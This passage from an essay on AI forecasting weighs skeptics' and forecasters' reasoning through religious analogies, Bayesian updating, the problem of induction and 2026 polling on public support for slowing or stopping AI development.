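Kelly found no evidence for any of the assumptions and concluded that the idea was "more akin to a religious belief". He also wrote that the assumptions might turn out to be true, which makes "myth" a strange word for them. A lack of evidence justifies doubting a claim but doesn't justify calling it false.

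Kelly's best point was that computing power was growing exponentially, but he could find no sign that intelligence was, by any measure. When he asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential growth in the inputs adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly took this to be nearly the opposite of an intelligence explosion. Chess ratings fit Kurzweil's description, since each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same number of points.

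AI's performance has now grown exponentially on one measure, METR's time horizon, which gives some support to the belief Kelly criticized in 2017. Neither Kelly nor the people he was criticizing could have known about this growth at the time, so he was right that they lacked evidence of this kind.

Other items on his list matter less than he suggests. There is still no evidence that intelligence can increase without limit, but a forecast that AI will surpass people doesn't require unlimited growth, because AI could level off soon after passing human ability.

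### Heaven in a machine

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared these hopes, as found in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil, with the salvation stories in ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the present world is deeply flawed, a better one is coming soon, and people will enter it in new, perfected bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a machine into which people will copy their minds. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* traces part of this outlook to the Middle Ages, when religious thinkers began to teach that technology could help bring about humanity's salvation.

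Fears about AI resemble religion too. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* compares modern predictions that technology will destroy civilization with Christian millenarian movements, whose members expected Christ to transform the world. It finds that the two have very similar psychological effects on believers, but argues that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately.

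After the First World War, many people reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive and would eventually end civilization. Weapons did get more destructive, and some of them foresaw the bombing of cities, but civilization has so far survived. A reader in 1930 who dismissed the whole argument because it sounded like the Book of Revelation would have missed its correct prediction about weapons.

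The same thing has happened in science. Georges Lemaître, who proposed around 1930 that the universe had expanded from a tiny, dense beginning, was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the biblical creation. The resemblance was real, but it had no bearing on whether the universe began that way. Astronomers settled the matter in the 1960s, when they detected the faint radiation that such a beginning would have left.

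The comparison with religion has one legitimate use. If people want to believe in a coming paradise, many will, whether or not it is coming, so the number of believers is little evidence that the forecast is true. Their wish to believe it is not evidence that the forecast is false, either.

### William Miller's arithmetic

Forecasters usually answer that people who take something on faith don't quantify their uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra and METR publish their calculations, state how uncertain they are and revise their figures. Kurzweil has bet on his predicted date.

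These are good habits, but a religious movement can have most of them. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, predicted in the 1830s that Christ would return around 1843. His method was to read the 2,300 days in a prophecy of Daniel as years and count them from 457 BC. His followers corrected an arithmetic error (there was no year zero, so the count ends in 1844) and eventually settled on October 22, 1844. When that day passed, many gave up the belief. Others decided that the prophecy had come true in heaven, where nobody could see it.

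Miller's movement had a date, a published calculation and a revision that fixed a real mistake. The followers who gave up treated the date as a test, while the others changed the claim until it could no longer be tested. So the same forecast can be an inference for one person and an article of faith for another, depending on how each responds when the forecast fails.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's mind in proportion to evidence, makes the difference precise:

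odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the belief is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose a year without growth in the longest time horizon among AI models has a 5 percent chance of happening if the trend is intact, perhaps because of a problem with the tests, and a 50 percent chance if the trend has ended. Each such year then divides the odds that the trend is intact by ten.

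| Confidence that the trend is intact | After one flat year | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Somebody who starts at 99.9 percent looks dogmatic for two years, but the third flat year brings them down to even odds. Only complete certainty never changes, and that includes the certainty of a skeptic who gives human-level AI no chance at all, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero.

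Kurzweil has kept the same date since 1999, and he has had little reason to change it because most other forecasters have moved toward it. His consistency still looks suspicious beside Cotra's revisions. His response in 2030, if no machine has passed as human, will be better evidence of whether he is relying on faith. He habitually grades late predictions "essentially correct," so he may not admit that he was wrong.

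Skeptics should also say what would prove them wrong. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. If it is, no achievement by an AI could show that he was wrong, but the claim "AI will never be smarter than humans" is meaningless too. Kelly also makes a testable prediction, that AIs will exceed people in many ways but "no one entity will do all we do better". A single system that did everything better than people would disprove it.

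Brooks gave a more concrete marker in 2017, when he wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He used this to show how far AI was from improving its own code. Models can now complete programming tasks that take a person about a week, so AI has passed any practical version of that marker. A skeptic could reply that the models don't really understand the code. That may be a serious philosophical position, but it helps a forecaster only if the skeptic names something a program with real understanding could do that these models cannot. The student could, for example, predict a program's output or find an error a teacher had planted in it. A skeptic who sets no such task has retreated to a claim nobody can check, as Miller's last followers did.

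### One, two, four, eight, sixteen

Even someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly has to assume that the past is some guide to the future. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove this assumption, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change tomorrow. The fact that the future has always resembled the past doesn't prove it either, because using that fact as evidence assumes the resemblance will continue.

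Hume's problem of induction applies to both sides of the argument over AI. A skeptic who expects growth to level off because other growth has leveled off is also relying on the past. It is more useful to ask which past pattern to extend, though the numbers alone are often not enough to decide.

Take the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Most people would say that the next number is 32. But draw a circle, mark points on its edge, and join every pair of points with a straight line, making sure that no three lines cross at the same place. One point leaves the circle in one piece. Two points cut it into 2 pieces, three into 4, four into 8 and five into 16. Six points cut it into 31. With n points, the number of pieces is:

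1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24

| Place in the series | Doubling | Pieces of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 64 | 57 |
| 10 | 512 | 256 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 5,036 |

The two rules give the same first five numbers and differ by only 3 percent on the sixth, but by the twentieth they are about a hundredfold apart. To choose between them, one has to know where the numbers came from, because studying the first five more carefully would not help. If they count bacteria that divide once an hour, the next number is 32, and if they count pieces of a circle, it is 31.

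The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general version of this puzzle in 1955. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. To solve the puzzle, Goodman proposed that people may extend patterns described in words with a long record of use in successful predictions, such as "green".

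"AI's time horizon doubles every four months" and "it doubles every four months until 2028 and then stops" both fit every measurement so far. The second forecast is contrived unless there is a reason to pick 2028. But if somebody showed that the money or electricity would run out that year, the second forecast would become the better one, even though the past measurements would be the same.

A trend therefore supports a prediction only as far as we have reason to think its causes will last. Bacteria double because each one divides, and they stop when the food is gone. Engineers in 2000 who expected clock speeds to keep rising had an excellent record to extend, but speeds had risen because voltage was falling, and voltage was about to stop falling. For AI, the known causes are growing spending, cheaper chips, better methods and new kinds of training. A forecaster who can say how long each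 is likely to last is making an inference, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Kurzweil explained his success by saying "Because I have a graph", but a graph alone is no reason to think a trend's causes will last. His law of accelerating returns does propose a cause, but later measurements did not show the speedup it predicted.

### Could anyone stop it?

AI progress depends partly on decisions that people could make differently. As of March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Their boards could cut those plans, and governments could refuse permission for new data centers. In surveys reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 percent in February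 and March to 61 percent in June and July. Most respondents took part in both waves, and opposition rose just as much among them, so the increase was not an accident of sampling.

Many people would like AI development to slow down or stop:

- In late September 2026, 58 percent of 1,000 registered American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports. Sixty-one percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.
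- Sixty-four percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- In Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France, between 45 and 51 percent favored pausing work on more powerful AI, and between 31 and 40 percent favored continuing. These figures come from a September poll described in a Ukrainian news report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

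How many Americans want to stop AI depends on the question. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 58 percent of about 2,000 Americans would push a button to stop AI from advancing. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few of 2,051 Americans wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down. The results may be compatible, since people would still have today's AI if it stopped advancing.

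Public opposition might not lead governments to act, but it does mean that "AI will probably keep improving" and "nobody could stop AI from improving" are different claims. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by some date if companies remain free to build it, and a 10 percent chance if governments step in. With a 25 percent chance that governments step in, the overall forecast is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10, or about 63 percent. The forecaster can expect the technology to arrive and still believe that people could prevent it.

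Governments have turned down faster technology before. In 1971 the United States Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, partly because of its cost and noise. Britain and France still built their own, Concorde, which shows how hard it is for one country to stop a technology alone. Yet Concorde retired in 2003, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since.

Belief in AI progress also helps cause it. Investors who expect better models pay for chips and researchers, developers use these to train better models, and the results persuade investors to pay for more. Moore's law had a similar effect when the chip industry used it as a target. In a poll of 1,000 American adults around New Year 2026, 74 percent expected the AI boom to continue that year and 15 percent expected a crash, according to Verasight's *74% of Americans expect the AI boom to continue* (2026). If investors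 came to expect a crash, they would stop funding the work, and progress would slow even if researchers had run into no technical limit.

A continuing trend is partly evidence of continuing confidence, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a law of nature. Nor is confidence always enough to keep progress on schedule. It brought billions of dollars to driverless cars, but their developers still missed their target dates by years.

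A forecast can also defeat itself. The more people believe warnings about superhuman AI, the more likely they are to support laws that prevent it. Believing that it is inevitable has the opposite effect, because people who think nothing can be done have no reason to try. The Los Angeles Times article quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries that self-driving trucks will take jobs like his but sees no way for him to control AI. "It's going to evolve," he said. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* describes a poll of readers who chose to respond, in which 46 percent wanted to stop AI development immediately, while commenters argued that it was already too late. If enough people who want to stop AI decide that it is too late, AI will continue to advance, and they will seem to have been right.
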